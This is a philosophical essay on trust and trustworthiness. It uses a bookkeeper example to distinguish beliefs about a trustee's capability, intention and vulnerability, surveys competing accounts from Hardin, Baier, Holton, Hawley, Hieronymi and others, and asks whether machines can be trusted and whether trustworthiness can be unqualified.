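# Trust between agents: beliefs about capabilities, vulnerabilities and intentions, and whether trustworthiness can be unqualified

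## What is meant by trust, trustworthiness and their parts

Trust is a relation between two agents in which one depends on the other for something that matters to it and that it cannot fully control. The agent that trusts is the *trustor*, the agent it trusts is the *trustee*, and what the trustor counts on the trustee to do or not do is the *task*. For example, a patient trusts a surgeon to operate well, and a parent trusts a babysitter not to leave the house. Agents include people, firms, public offices and, on some accounts, machines, though philosophers and social scientists have mostly written about trust between two people.

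People trust because they can do little alone. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, a philosophical study, calls trust an "agency multiplier" because someone who depends on others for food, news and repairs gets far more done than someone who tries to manage them all herself. But trusting is risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that nobody needs to trust where a guarantee exists. In a lecture put online by the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Onora O'Neill concludes that because people place trust without guarantees, they will sometimes place it badly.

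Researchers disagree about how settled the concept of trust is. Schilke, Reimann and Cook, in *Trust in Social Relations*, a review of the sociology of trust, see a consensus emerging that trust is the willingness of one party to become vulnerable to another whose actions it does not control. Robbins (2016), in *What is Trust?*, found the literature "fragmented and balkanized", with little agreement on where trust comes from. Both may be right, since researchers can share a definition of trust and still disagree about its sources. Part of the trouble is that they use the same word for several different things.

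### An attitude, an act, and plain reliance

Trust can mean either the trustor's attitude toward the trustee or an act, such as handing over a key, lending money or telling a secret. Smart, Hall and Boniface (2021), in *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness*, a paper on national identity systems, call these trust-as-attitude and trust-as-action.

The difference between the attitude and the act matters because only the act puts anything at stake. In an example from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a supervisor risks nothing by thinking highly of an employee, but she takes a risk when she lets him handle an important account. In their model, the trustor acts when her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation, so the same attitude can lead her to hand over a small account and keep a large one. Some definitions add a decision between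 the attitude and the act. The one used in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study of language models, starts with a belief about someone's reliability or competence, followed by a decision that weighs risks against benefits, and then an act such as delegating a task.

Trust as an attitude and trust as an act can each occur without the other. A man may trust a surgeon for thirty years and never need an operation. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a coworker but works with him as if he trusted him, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for doing the employee any harm. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour has to account for such cases.

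*Reliance* is broader than trust. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will happen or work, whatever one thinks of any motives behind it. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, wrote that a person who relies on an event plans around the supposition that it will occur, but may still doubt that it will. People rely on chairs and the weather, but most philosophers would not say that they trust either. They also rely on other people without trusting them. A blackmailer relies on his victim to pay. An employee whose boss punishes people for bringing bad news can rely on the boss to do it again, so he keeps bad news to himself.

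Trust is more than reliance, and the usual clue to the difference is how the trustor feels when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock fails to ring is disappointed, but if a friend promised to wake her and forgot, she feels let down, perhaps betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no ground for complaint on a day without leftovers. If the two have made a habit of eating together and have talked about tomorrow's meal, the colleague has in effect committed himself, and the other person may reasonably expect an apology if there is no food. Hawley thinks the commitment makes the difference, while others look to the trustee's motives.

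### Trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness* is the trustee's actual fitness to be trusted, whereas trust is something the trustor has or does. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review that compares several disciplines, reports that philosophy and psychology agree on this distinction. The distinction matters because a trustor can trust an agent that is not trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

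The Stanford Encyclopedia separates *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, which goes to a person who really is trustworthy. Suppose a landlord rings a new tenant's previous landlord, reads his bank statements and finds everything in order before letting him a flat. The tenant has forged the statements and had a friend pose as the previous landlord, and he leaves after four months without paying. The landlord's trust was justified, because she had good evidence for it, but it was misplaced, or not well grounded, because the tenant was not trustworthy.

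An honest and skilful mechanic might open a garage in a town where his predecessor cheated everyone. Drivers would go on to the next town because they don't trust him, though nothing about him is at fault. If they came to trust him, his trustworthiness would not change.

More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. O'Neill made this point about auditors in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, arguing that trust benefits the people who place it only if they place it well, though badly placed trust can greatly benefit those who make a living by deceiving others.

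### "A trusts B to do X"

People seldom trust anyone with everything, so the political theorist Russell Hardin gave trust the form "A trusts B to do X". Most philosophers have used this form or something close to it. Logicians would call it a *three-place relation* between a trustor, a trustee and a task. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants during a holiday but not to look after your daughter. Variants of the form replace the task with a valued thing (A trusts B *with* the child) or a whole field of activity (A trusts B *in* money matters). Mayer and colleagues made the same point in management research, writing that anyone who hears "Do you trust them?" should ask back, "trust them to do what?"

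Ordinary speech also has shorter forms. "A trusts B" leaves out the task, and "B is trustworthy" leaves out both the task and the trustor. The last form expresses *unqualified trustworthiness*.

Accounts of trust from different disciplines and decades often require A to think two things about B, that B is able to do what A trusts B to do and that B intends to do it. The psychologist Morton Deutsch wrote in 1960 that the trustor must be confident of the other's "ability and intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia lists competence and willingness, which are much the same.

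*Capability* is what the trustee is able to do. It is more specific than general cleverness, since an excellent engineer may be hopeless with customers. It includes skill at the task and also anything the trustee could do *against* the trustor, such as a locksmith's ability to open the lock they were hired to fit.

*Intention* is what the trustee is set to do with that capability. This includes conscious plans and settled dispositions, such as a habit of keeping promises that the trustee hardly thinks about. Mayer and colleagues divide intention into benevolence, meaning that the trustee wishes this particular trustor well, and integrity, meaning that the trustee holds to principles the trustor can accept. Ability is their third factor, and they use the example of a mentor to show that each of the three can be missing on its own. A manager with great ability and integrity may have no special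 attachment to a junior colleague, and may use what the junior confides about his mistakes to benefit the company at the junior's expense. A well-meaning manager who does not know what to tell whom in the organisation can wreck the junior's career.

The third thing A has beliefs about is B's *vulnerability*, a weakness through which other people or circumstances can make B fail or turn B against A. It gets less attention in this literature, at least under a name of its own. Smart and colleagues describe something close to it in their example of a courier who is trusted to deliver a parcel by eight in the evening and is fully disposed to do so. Outside forces may still prevent him, and philosophers then say that something has "masked" the disposition, which is still there but does not show. Simpson describes something similar when he remarks that trust is unstable where the trustee is "susceptible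 to temptation", though here the trustee fails because his intention gives way, while the courier's does not change. Both had a weakness beforehand that a well-informed trustor would have wanted to know about.

The line between a bad intention and a vulnerability is not perfectly sharp. A clerk who has waited years for a chance to steal has a bad intention. A clerk who never thought of stealing until a lender threatened his family had a vulnerability, but once he gives in, he has a bad intention too.

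### Whose vulnerability?

The literature on trust often uses the word "vulnerability", but nearly always for the vulnerability of the trustor, whereas this report uses it for that of the trusted party. Schilke and colleagues define trust as willingness to become vulnerable, and Mayer and colleagues say that being vulnerable implies having something important to lose. Both mean the trustor. So does the philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper set off much of the modern debate. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she recalled her first attempt at defining trust, as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will.

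Here, *exposure* means what the trustor stands to lose if the trustee fails, and *vulnerability* means a weakness in the trustee. If a traveller leaves her passport at a hotel desk, her exposure is the passport and the trip that depends on it. A night porter who falls asleep easily, or a drawer with a broken lock, is a vulnerability on the hotel's side. Either can be reduced without changing the other. For example, the traveller could reduce her exposure by leaving a photocopy instead, but the lock would still be broken. The two are not wholly independent, though, because a thief will try harder to find out when the porter sleeps if the contents of the drawer are more valuable.

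### The bookkeeper

The case of a bookkeeper at a small furniture firm shows how these terms fit together. She has kept the firm's accounts accurately and on time for years. She likes the owner and wants the firm to do well. Because her work requires it, she sees every invoice, knows what every customer pays, and can send money from the firm's bank account. She is also in debt, and her lender is losing patience.

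The owner is the trustor, the bookkeeper is the trustee, and the task is to keep the accounts and pay the bills. Her capability is her skill and her access, and the access that lets her pay a timber merchant would also let her pay herself. Her intention is good, and her vulnerability is the debt. The owner's exposure is the money in the account and whatever a competitor could do with his customer list.

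An owner may believe that a worker can do the job, that she intends to do it honestly, and that nobody can pressure her. He can be wrong about any one of these and right about the other two.

He may be wrong about her capability. The firm begins to sell abroad, where other tax rules apply, and he assumes that because she is so good with the domestic accounts, she will manage the foreign ones. She does her best and nobody puts pressure on her, but the returns are wrong. He could also underestimate what she can do. If he thinks the bank lets her prepare payments but not release them, when she can do both, his exposure is larger than he knows.

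His mistake may concern her intention. Suppose she is as competent as he believes, she has no debt that troubles her, and no outsider has approached her. But she has decided that he underpays her, so she adds a few hours to her timesheet every week.

He may also misjudge her vulnerability, as in the original case, where she is in debt. She is skilled and means well, and everything he believes about her character is true when he gives her the password. Some months later, the lender offers to cancel her debt if she makes one payment to a supplier that does not exist. She may refuse. If she accepts, the owner will probably say that he misjudged her character, although his mistake was about her situation. She could also fail him unintentionally, if a fraudster who has learned that she is worried and overworked slips a false invoice past her.

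So far we have considered only the owner's expectations of her. A tax inspector wants complete and truthful returns, including the entries that cost the firm money, and to him her affection for the owner is a possible reason for doubt. The owner may hope that she will read every unclear rule in the firm's favour. A rival firm would like to see the customer list. If the rival pays off her debt and she delivers the list every month without fail, it can depend on her precisely because she has betrayed the owner. Her skill, access and debt are the same facts for all three parties, but the debt worries the owner because it gives the rival a way to recruit her.

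The case raises two questions. The first is whether trust consists only of these three kinds of belief. An owner who held all three about his bookkeeper might trust her or might only be relying on her, and philosophers dispute whether trust has to be a belief at all. The second is whether anyone can call the bookkeeper, or any other person, trustworthy without saying to whom, for what and under which conditions.

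## Philosophical argument: is trust only a set of beliefs?

The owner of the furniture firm believes that his bookkeeper can keep the accounts, that she means to keep them honestly, and that nobody can turn her against him. On the belief view of trust, he needs nothing more to trust her. Some critics describe people who hold all the right beliefs about someone and still do not trust that person, which would mean that belief is not enough for trust. Others describe people who trust without believing, which would mean that belief is not necessary.

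Philosophers have tested their accounts of trust on three cases in particular. In the first, according to legend, Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg set their clocks by his punctual daily walk. In the second, a swindler relies on his victim's good nature when he asks her for money. In the third, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Victoria McGeer, parents leave a teenager in charge of the house or the car. They think she may well abuse their trust, but they hope that this will make her more responsible in time. Most philosophers say that the neighbours and the swindler rely on someone without trusting that person, but they disagree about the parents.

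### Trust as belief

Russell Hardin gave the belief view its best-known form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a trustworthy person wants to maintain her relationship with the trustor and therefore counts his interests among her own. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*. For example, a bookkeeper who hopes to work at a firm for another ten years has her own reason to look after the owner's money, and the owner trusts her if he expects her to recognize that reason. He need not think that she is fond of him or unusually virtuous.

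Hardin put trust in the same category as knowledge and belief, and concluded that nobody can simply decide to trust. An owner who suspects his bookkeeper of theft cannot talk himself out of it because suspicion is bad for business. If someone offered him a thousand pounds to trust the bookkeeper, he could earn it only by pretending. He can decide to give her the password, but that is a decision about how to act, and it doesn't change his opinion of her.

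Hieronymi (2008) defends a similar conclusion in *The Reasons of Trust*. She argues that fully trusting someone to do something involves believing that he will do it, and that people cannot believe something for reasons they think have no bearing on whether it is true. The fact that trust would be good for the team, or that suspicion would hurt a friend's feelings, has no bearing on whether the person will do what he is trusted to do. So nobody can fully trust for such reasons, even if the reasons show that trust would be worth having. Hieronymi adds that the more someone needs such reasons to overcome her doubts, the less she trusts.

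The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to Hardin's choice of motive. In its example, an employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His interest in continuing the relationship leads him to look after most of their interests, which makes him trustworthy by Hardin's test, but the women would hardly agree if they knew his reason. A defender of Hardin could answer that they may trust him to pay their wages but not to respect them, since we trust people to do particular things. The defender could add that the motive matters as evidence, because it helps the women predict how he would treat someone who no longer interested him. I think both answers are good, but the women would have a complaint against him even if his behaviour never changed, and a theory concerned only with predictions cannot account for that complaint.

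### Kant's neighbours

The neighbours hold beliefs of all three kinds about Kant. They think he is able to walk, that he has a fixed habit of setting out at the same hour, and that hardly anything will keep him indoors. If he stays at home one afternoon to read, their clocks will be wrong and they may be annoyed, but he will not have wronged them. Anyone who equates trust with a low estimate of risk has to say that the neighbours trusted him. Hardin does not have to, because their interests play no part in Kant's reasons for walking.

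In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier argues instead that someone who trusts depends on the other person's goodwill. She starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about, so they have to leave some of it with others. If a friend looking after her stamp collection sells it, he shows that he lacked the goodwill she was counting on, and she feels betrayed. Kant's neighbours count only on his habit, so they can be disappointed but not betrayed.

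However, trust does not seem to require goodwill. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. In Onora O'Neill's counterexample, which Nguyen repeats in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, a patient trusts a doctor only for her professionalism. Karen Jones at first proposed broadening "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and similar traits, but she later worried that the word had become a "meaningless catchall" for any decent motive.

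Richard Holton argued that trust differs from mere reliance in the attitude of the trustor. We trust people when we rely on them from the *participant stance*, the attitude we take towards those we hold responsible for what they do. This stance includes a readiness to feel gratitude or resentment and, in the case of trust, betrayal. On this view, the people of Königsberg who told the time by Kant's regular walks did not trust him, because they relied on him only as they would on a clock.

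Katherine Hawley thought that this still counted too many cases as trust. Her partner may treat her as a responsible person and rely on her to cook dinner every night, but if he knows that she has made no commitment to cook, he has no cause to feel betrayed when she doesn't. On Hawley's account, A trusts B to do something if A believes that B has a commitment to do it and will do it, whether or not the commitment is B's reason for doing it. The commitment may be unspoken, trivial or unwelcome, and B may have made it to someone other than A. Kant never committed to walking past his neighbours' windows, but if he had promised the town council that he would do so at half past three, his neighbours could have trusted him to keep his word.

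Hawley's account also covers distrust, which she takes to be a refusal to rely on someone you believe has a commitment. Critics have offered counterexamples to her accounts of both trust and distrust. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship sank. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, and he trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up officers first. They picked up the officers first, and he felt betrayed. Hawley might reply that rescuers also have a commitment to save whoever is in most danger. Jason D'Cruz's example is harder to answer. A financier buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. He believes they have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do so, but it would be odd to say that he distrusts them.

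All of this is compatible with the belief view, because Hawley's account is also a belief view and only adds one more belief. The trustor must believe something about what he may fairly expect of the trustee, as well as about what she will do. The owner of the furniture firm easily meets this condition, since the bookkeeper took the job.

Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists in relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will hold. A man crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground because he has nothing else to stand on, but he tests it at every step. On a pavement he thinks about other things, and if it gives way he reacts with shock, which Nguyen is willing to call a sense of betrayal. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) points out that on this account the people of Königsberg would trust Kant as soon as they stopped wondering whether he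 would come, which puts Nguyen at odds with nearly everyone else who discusses the example.

The unquestioning attitude is separate from belief. A climber can be quite sure of her rope and still check it before every climb, and a tired climber may skip the check without having formed any opinion about the rope. This is a problem for a belief theorist who replies that someone who has stopped asking simply has a firm belief. Nguyen thinks that the unquestioning attitude is one form of trust and that the other accounts describe another.

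### The swindler

Holton used a swindler as a counterexample to Baier's account of trust. The swindler believes that his victim is kind, has money in the bank, and is too lonely to hang up. He relies on her goodwill, as Baier's account requires, but he does not trust her. If she refuses to pay, he has wasted his time, but she has not betrayed him.

The trickster is also a problem for Jones's early theory. In 1996 she defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the person will be moved directly and favourably by the thought that we are counting on them. She added the expectation to explain why people sometimes object to being trusted. Nobody minds being thought kind, so what they mind is the burden of being counted on. But Hieronymi observes that a trickster can meet both conditions, since his tearful story works only if his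 victim is moved by the thought that he depends on her.

Philip Pettit, later with McGeer, based an account of trust on this kind of responsiveness. When A openly relies on B, A gives B a new reason to do what A is relying on B to do, and a trustworthy B finds that reason compelling. On this account, Kant's neighbours don't trust him as long as he doesn't know they are watching. The swindler does seem to trust his victim, unless "expect" is meant in the sense in which a teacher expects her pupils to behave. He predicts that his plea will influence the victim, but he hardly thinks that it should. Zac Cogley repaired the goodwill account similarly, by requiring the trustor to believe that the other person *owes* him goodwill.

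A modified version of the swindler case is also a problem for Hardin and Hawley. If the swindler courts a widow who looks after his interests because she badly wants the relationship to last, she encapsulates his interests, and Hardin would have to say that he trusts her. If she promises to send the money on Friday, the swindler believes that she has a commitment and will keep it, which is all that Hawley requires. Hawley could answer that a promise obtained by fraud does not bind, or accept that a crook can trust an honest woman to keep her word. Holton has less to explain, because the swindler is not ready to feel betrayed. On Nguyen's account, the swindler doesn't trust her as long as he listens for every hint of suspicion in her voice.

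Hieronymi admits that the swindler is a problem for belief theorists too. He may believe, correctly and on good evidence, that his victim is trustworthy, and use that fact only to predict what the victim will do. So believing that someone is trustworthy does not amount to trusting them. She replies that it matters how the trustor forms the belief. Suppose a friend is accused of a serious mistake at work and tells you that she didn't make it. If you work out how often she tells the truth and raise your estimate of her innocence accordingly, you are treating her as a reliable source of evidence, when she wanted you to believe *her*. Hieronymi borrows from Richard Moran the idea that a speaker who tells someone something offers to answer for its truth, and that a hearer who believes her accepts the offer and holds her responsible.

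Hieronymi notes that a swindler might also rely on such an offer, so she needs a further condition, and she calls the one she proposes very preliminary. The belief view therefore has a gap in its account of what trust is. This gap may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid losses, because the swindler could predict what the widow will do better than the widow's best friend could.

### The parents and the teenager

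The parents raise the opposite difficulty, since they seem to trust their daughter without believing that she will behave. In Holton's own example, from drama classes, a student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed, the others spin her round, and she lets herself fall backwards for them to catch. Just before she falls she may be very unsure of them, and she feels as if she is deciding whether to trust them. Holton thought we should take that feeling at face value. On his account the parents can also decide to trust their daughter, if they rely on her and are ready to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that they would be ready to feel betrayed, because they half expected her to have a party and could hardly feel betrayed if she did.

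Hieronymi replies by distinguishing two students in the circle. One asks herself whether these people will catch her, concludes that they will, and falls. She may still be frightened, but she regards the fear as irrational. The other can't decide whether they will catch her, but falls anyway because the exercise is good for the group. Her fear is reasonable, since she doesn't know what will happen. Hieronymi says that this second student *entrusts* herself to the others, and that only the first, who believes they will catch her, has full-fledged trust.

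She supports the distinction with a story about a dinner appointment. You have agreed to meet someone at a restaurant, and then learn that all her friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening, at her favourite place. You doubt that she will come but decide to go and wait. When she arrives and you tell her how you overcame your doubts, she minds that you had them and is not flattered. If she had stood you up several times before, she could ask for no more than your decision to come, and people would call that decision trust.

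You cannot make such a decision about the accused friend. Holton thought that you could decide to trust her to speak truthfully and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi answers that you would then know that you had acquired the belief for reasons unconnected with its truth, and a rational person who notices this loses the belief. You can decide to give your friend the benefit of the doubt or lend her money for a lawyer, but you cannot decide to believe her. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises the more general puzzle of how trust could be a kind of reliance, given that people rely on things for practical reasons and trust does not respond to such reasons.

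Jones answers the belief theorist differently. She held that trust can be justified where belief is not, because optimism is partly a feeling. Optimism also affects how we interpret what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". When the car comes back an hour late, an optimistic father thinks there was traffic, and a suspicious one thinks the driver was drinking. Hieronymi replies that in such cases we can justify the act of lending the car, and that we can do so without any special feeling. That seems right about the car, but it doesn't answer the point about interpretation, because the two fathers have the same evidence and will soon have different beliefs.

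Pettit's account suits the parents best. By openly relying on their daughter they give her a new reason to behave, and if this works they will have helped to make her trustworthy. A belief theorist can accept this, because if the parents think that the gesture will move her, that can give them a reason to believe she will behave. Hardin could add that a girl who wants to borrow the car again has an interest in bringing it back. But McGeer's parents are thinking of the longer term. They may think that lending her the car is a sound policy even though they expect her to dent it this weekend. In that case they don't believe that she will bring it back safely, even if they are right to lend it. Hawley would have to say that they don't trust her to do so, since they doubt that she will keep her commitment, and Nguyen would agree if they lie awake listening for the car.

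Many parents are sure of their daughter's goodwill and know that she can drive, but doubt that she can say no when friends turn up at ten o'clock wanting a lift to the coast. Baier's condition is then met, because the parents rely on her goodwill. They hold favourable beliefs about her capability and her intention, and an unfavourable one about her vulnerability. Described this way, the case shows people acting on two favourable beliefs in spite of a third, and is no longer an example of trust without belief.

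### Whether beliefs leave anything over

In *On Trust*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Wentworth defends an extreme form of the belief view. Phrases such as "I decided to trust her" seem to him a kind of error, because beliefs follow from evidence and leave nothing to decide. When someone makes a claim, he asks what led her to make it and whether that process tends to produce true claims. If Alice says that a drug prevents pancreatic cancer, he ignores the claim if she got it from a reporter who probably misread a weak study, but treats it as strong evidence if she is a friend who likes to go through the methods and statistics of papers. Once he has assessed claims this way, he sees little need for a concept of trust.

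The same method works for acts. The owner can ask what has kept his bookkeeper honest so far, and whether it would still keep her honest if her lender pressed her to repay.

Wentworth guesses that by trust other people mean something like a contract, in which Alice agrees to say true things and her listener agrees to believe her, and to punish her somehow if she turns out to be wrong. The threat gives Alice a reason to be accurate, which gives the listener a reason to believe her. Wentworth rarely finds such a contract worth entering. Many people judge evidence so badly that they would break it without noticing, as his mother does when she repeats what she has read in the news. The terms are seldom spelled out, and it takes work to prove a claim false and more work to punish anyone for it. The contract also gives Alice a motive to hide her mistake if she discovers it later. These objections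 concern his mother's capability and Alice's incentives, so Wentworth is using two of the three kinds of belief without calling them "trust".

Several readers replied in the comments that trust is something one does. One of them defined it, as many researchers do, as willingness to be vulnerable. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that another person is on her side can choose a plan that pays off if he is and hurts her if he isn't, or one that protects her against the remaining 5 per cent. Her belief is the same either way, so the choice must be something other than belief. Another reader compared trust to investing, and a third noted that security engineers call any part of a system "trusted" if it has the power to break the system's security.

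Wentworth can agree with most of this. He says that people decide by weighing outcomes after they have settled what they believe. He and his readers would agree that a person first forms a belief and then chooses how much to risk on it, but they differ over which step to call trust. Experiments are needed to find out whether people risk only as much as their beliefs warrant.

Other comments are harder to translate into Wentworth's terms. One man used to ask why whenever his former wife wanted something done. He was curious, but she took the question as a lack of respect and complained that he did not trust her. Another reader suggested, as Pettit does, that people who see that someone depends on them tend to feel responsible and behave better. Wentworth makes an exception for self-fulfilling prophecies but doubts that they are central to what people mean by deciding to trust, although they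 are central to what the parents McGeer describes are doing.

### Trustees that are not persons

Suppose the furniture firm replaces the bookkeeper with a program. If "intention" covers whatever a trustee is set to do, the program has one, because it is set to match invoices to payments and perhaps to do a few things its makers did not foresee. Most of the accounts discussed so far require more than this. Baier requires a trustee with goodwill, Hardin one with interests, Pettit one that can find a reason compelling, and Holton one that the owner can sensibly hold responsible. Viehoff calls such accounts agent-centred. They imply that a person who trusts a vacuum robot is either speaking loosely or making a mistake.

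Ryan and Al think the mistake does harm. Ryan, whom Viehoff quotes, wrote in 2020 that trust in AI is misplaced "quasi trust", which may deceive people about what AI can do and "obfuscate responsibility by AI companies". Al argued in 2022 that talk of trustworthy AI may suggest that a company shares responsibility with its system, or bears none when the system fails. He added that trusting a person may make them try harder, whereas trusting an artefact has no such effect.

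Viehoff defends trust in machines by asking instead which concept of trust people would do best to have. He thinks it should separate trust from reliance, explain why trust can be rational and how it leads to cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. He compares the agent-centred concept with a wider one such as Nguyen's and finds neither clearly better. On feelings, for instance, he notes that a lecturer whose student misses an online appointment is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that all failures of trust involve an unexpected reversal. This looks too weak, since Kant's neighbours, who merely relied on his regular walks, would also have been surprised if he had missed one. Viehoff concedes that the wider concept has difficulties with the Kant case,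 but argues that the narrower one is of little help to people who must decide how far to build a technology into their lives.

Viehoff thinks either concept would work if everyone knew which one they were using. Ryan and Al worry that people will mix the two, applying the word "trust" to machines while still expecting loyalty and goodwill from them. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who were willing to judge AI agents by their trustworthiness were no more likely to hold them fully responsible. He also points out that if nobody can trust a machine, as the narrow concept implies, nobody can distrust one either. People who have to use a system that serves a large company's aims could then say only that they prefer not to rely on it, and he wants them to be able to say something angrier. He admits that the balance of good and bad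 effects is partly an empirical question, and he has no data to settle it.

Philip Nickel's account, which Viehoff finds attractive, avoids some of this trouble. On his account, a doctor who trusts a diagnostic system gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose, but if it fails, she blames its designer. In *What is it like to trust a rock?*, Lewis and Marsh propose a functionalist model, which explains trust by what it does for the trustor, so the trustee does not need an inner life.

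Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in a machine is not always trust in its makers. First, a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since she bought it, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. Second, the builders of some learning algorithms don't understand how their own products work, so confidence in the builders isn't enough to predict what the product will do. The second reason applies with more force to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Such agents also make it harder to say that machines have no intentions in any sense, though no easier to say whom to blame.

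### Disputes about the word and disputes about whom to trust

Baier and Nguyen could agree on every fact about Königsberg and still disagree about whether the neighbours trusted Kant. Holton and Hieronymi could likewise agree on what the hesitant student believes, fears and does, and still disagree about whether the student trusts. Both disputes are mostly about what the word "trust" means, and settling them would not change what the neighbours or the student do.

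The dispute about motives is different because motives affect whether someone will stay honest when circumstances change. Suppose the owner can choose between three equally honest bookkeepers. One wants to keep her job, one is fond of him, and one would be ashamed to keep false books for anybody. He then announces that the firm will close in June. By May, the first has lost the interest that Hardin's account depends on, the second may stay loyal unless he quarrels with her, and the third has the same reason to be honest as before. If the owner had considered only whether they would keep honest books that week, he would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

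If, as Jones suggests, trust makes the owner interpret every odd payment charitably, he will be slow to notice that something is wrong. He would do well to have someone who trusts the bookkeeper less check the accounts once a year. On Pettit's account, he should be careful how he does this, because a bookkeeper who feels watched may stop treating the owner's reliance as a reason to do well. We can't determine the size of either effect by argument.

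The bookkeeper's debt would remain a danger on any of these accounts, because she could meet the conditions set by Hardin, Baier, Hawley and Pettit all at once and still give in if her lender pressured her.

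## Philosophical argument: can anyone be trustworthy without qualification?

If the bookkeeper looks for work elsewhere, the owner of the furniture firm may write in her reference that she is trustworthy. This is a claim of unqualified, or *one-place*, trustworthiness. "She is trustworthy to me" is a *two-place* claim, and "She is trustworthy to me when it comes to the accounts" is a *three-place* claim. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu adds two more places, for context and time. A bookkeeper whom the owner could safely trust in March may be a risk in June, when her lender wants his money.

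Most philosophers think the longer claims are the accurate ones and that the owner's reference is shorthand for one of them. Smart and colleagues argue instead that a trustee could be trustworthy without qualification, and they would like national identity systems to be trustworthy in this way.

### The case for relativity

Smart and colleagues first present the case against their own view. They start from the natural idea that a trustworthy agent is disposed to do what others trust it to do. Now suppose a terrorist trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car does so, it seems trustworthy to him but not to the pedestrians. If it agrees but then takes him to the police station, the reverse is true. It cannot satisfy both, and no fact about the car determines whose side we should take. So anyone who calls the car trustworthy has to say to whom.

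The example of a military drone supports the same conclusion. A drone that serves the blue army is trustworthy to blue soldiers partly because it acts against red soldiers.

The car example may show only that trustworthiness varies with the task, because the terrorist trusts the car to hit the crowd while the pedestrians trust it to stay on the road. Smart and colleagues have a plainer case in which the trustor varies. Jane does whatever Sarah trusts her to do, but always lets Bill down. If both of them tell her a secret, she keeps Sarah's and repeats Bill's. Even if keeping Sarah's secret and keeping Bill's count as two different tasks, Jane's trustworthiness still depends on who trusts her, because the description of each task names the trustor.

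The argument from limited competence starts from a remark by Robbins, whom Smart and colleagues quote. He might trust his wife to edit a paper or to be faithful, but not to give medical advice or fly a plane. She wishes him well in every case, but her ability varies. If trustworthiness requires ability as well as goodwill, she is trustworthy as an editor but not as a pilot, and anyone who calls her trustworthy has to specify what she can be trusted to do. Robbins concludes only that his *beliefs* about her trustworthiness vary from matter to matter. The argument also requires those beliefs to be true, as they presumably are here.

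Smart and colleagues notice an odd consequence of this line of thought. There are finitely many things that a person can do and infinitely many that she cannot, so if every inability makes her less trustworthy, everyone is infinitely untrustworthy. Nobody could improve, either, since a woman who learns to fly a plane still has infinitely many inabilities.

One reply distinguishes failing to be trustworthy from being *untrustworthy*. According to *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), calling someone untrustworthy criticises her moral character, but recognising that she shouldn't be relied on in some domain need not. A shy man's friends don't insult him by not relying on him to be gregarious. On this view, Robbins's wife is not an untrustworthy pilot, because she isn't a pilot. But she isn't a trustworthy pilot either, which is enough for the argument from limited competence.

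### Keeping trust and declining it

Smart and colleagues reply to both arguments by asking what makes someone good at promising. Someone who is good at it keeps her promises but also avoids making promises she can't keep, and nobody can accuse her of breaking a promise she never made. A man who promises to repay a loan when he has no prospect of doing so has promised badly, even if he later wins the lottery and pays it back.

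Smart and colleagues think that trust works the same way. If Robbins asked his wife to fly a plane, she would refuse, which would stop him from trusting her to do something she would fail at. They take this as a sign that she *is* trustworthy. If Jane tells Bill plainly that she won't keep his secrets, he has no right to feel betrayed when she repeats them. Likewise, the drone has never given red force any reason to expect its help. A blue soldier who refuses to defect is not untrustworthy, and they doubt that even the other side would consider him so.

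On the *expectation-oriented account*, someone who trusts an agent expects it to do something and may be wrong. The trustee can prevent this error either by doing what the truster expects or by telling the truster that it won't. A trustworthy agent is disposed to minimize such errors. It is trustworthy without qualification if it gives all such errors the same weight, whoever makes them. It doesn't have to treat everyone alike. For example, Jane may help Sarah and refuse to help Bill, as long as she misleads neither of them.

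Failing to meet an expectation can make someone untrustworthy only if the expectation comes with an attempt to trust them. If a man expects a woman to be bad at maths because he is prejudiced, she does not become untrustworthy by being good at it.

This account removes the puzzle about infinite untrustworthiness, because a person who admits she can't do something causes no error by being unable to do it. More surprisingly, the terrorist's car is trustworthy if it refuses to drive into the crowd, but if it agrees and then drives to the police station, it has deceived its passenger, which counts against its trustworthiness. Most people would be glad of the deception. That result is acceptable if trustworthiness is only one good quality among others. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a philosophical paper on how the two concepts fit together, describes trustworthiness as "something less than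 a virtue" and notes that it can serve bad ends as easily as good ones.

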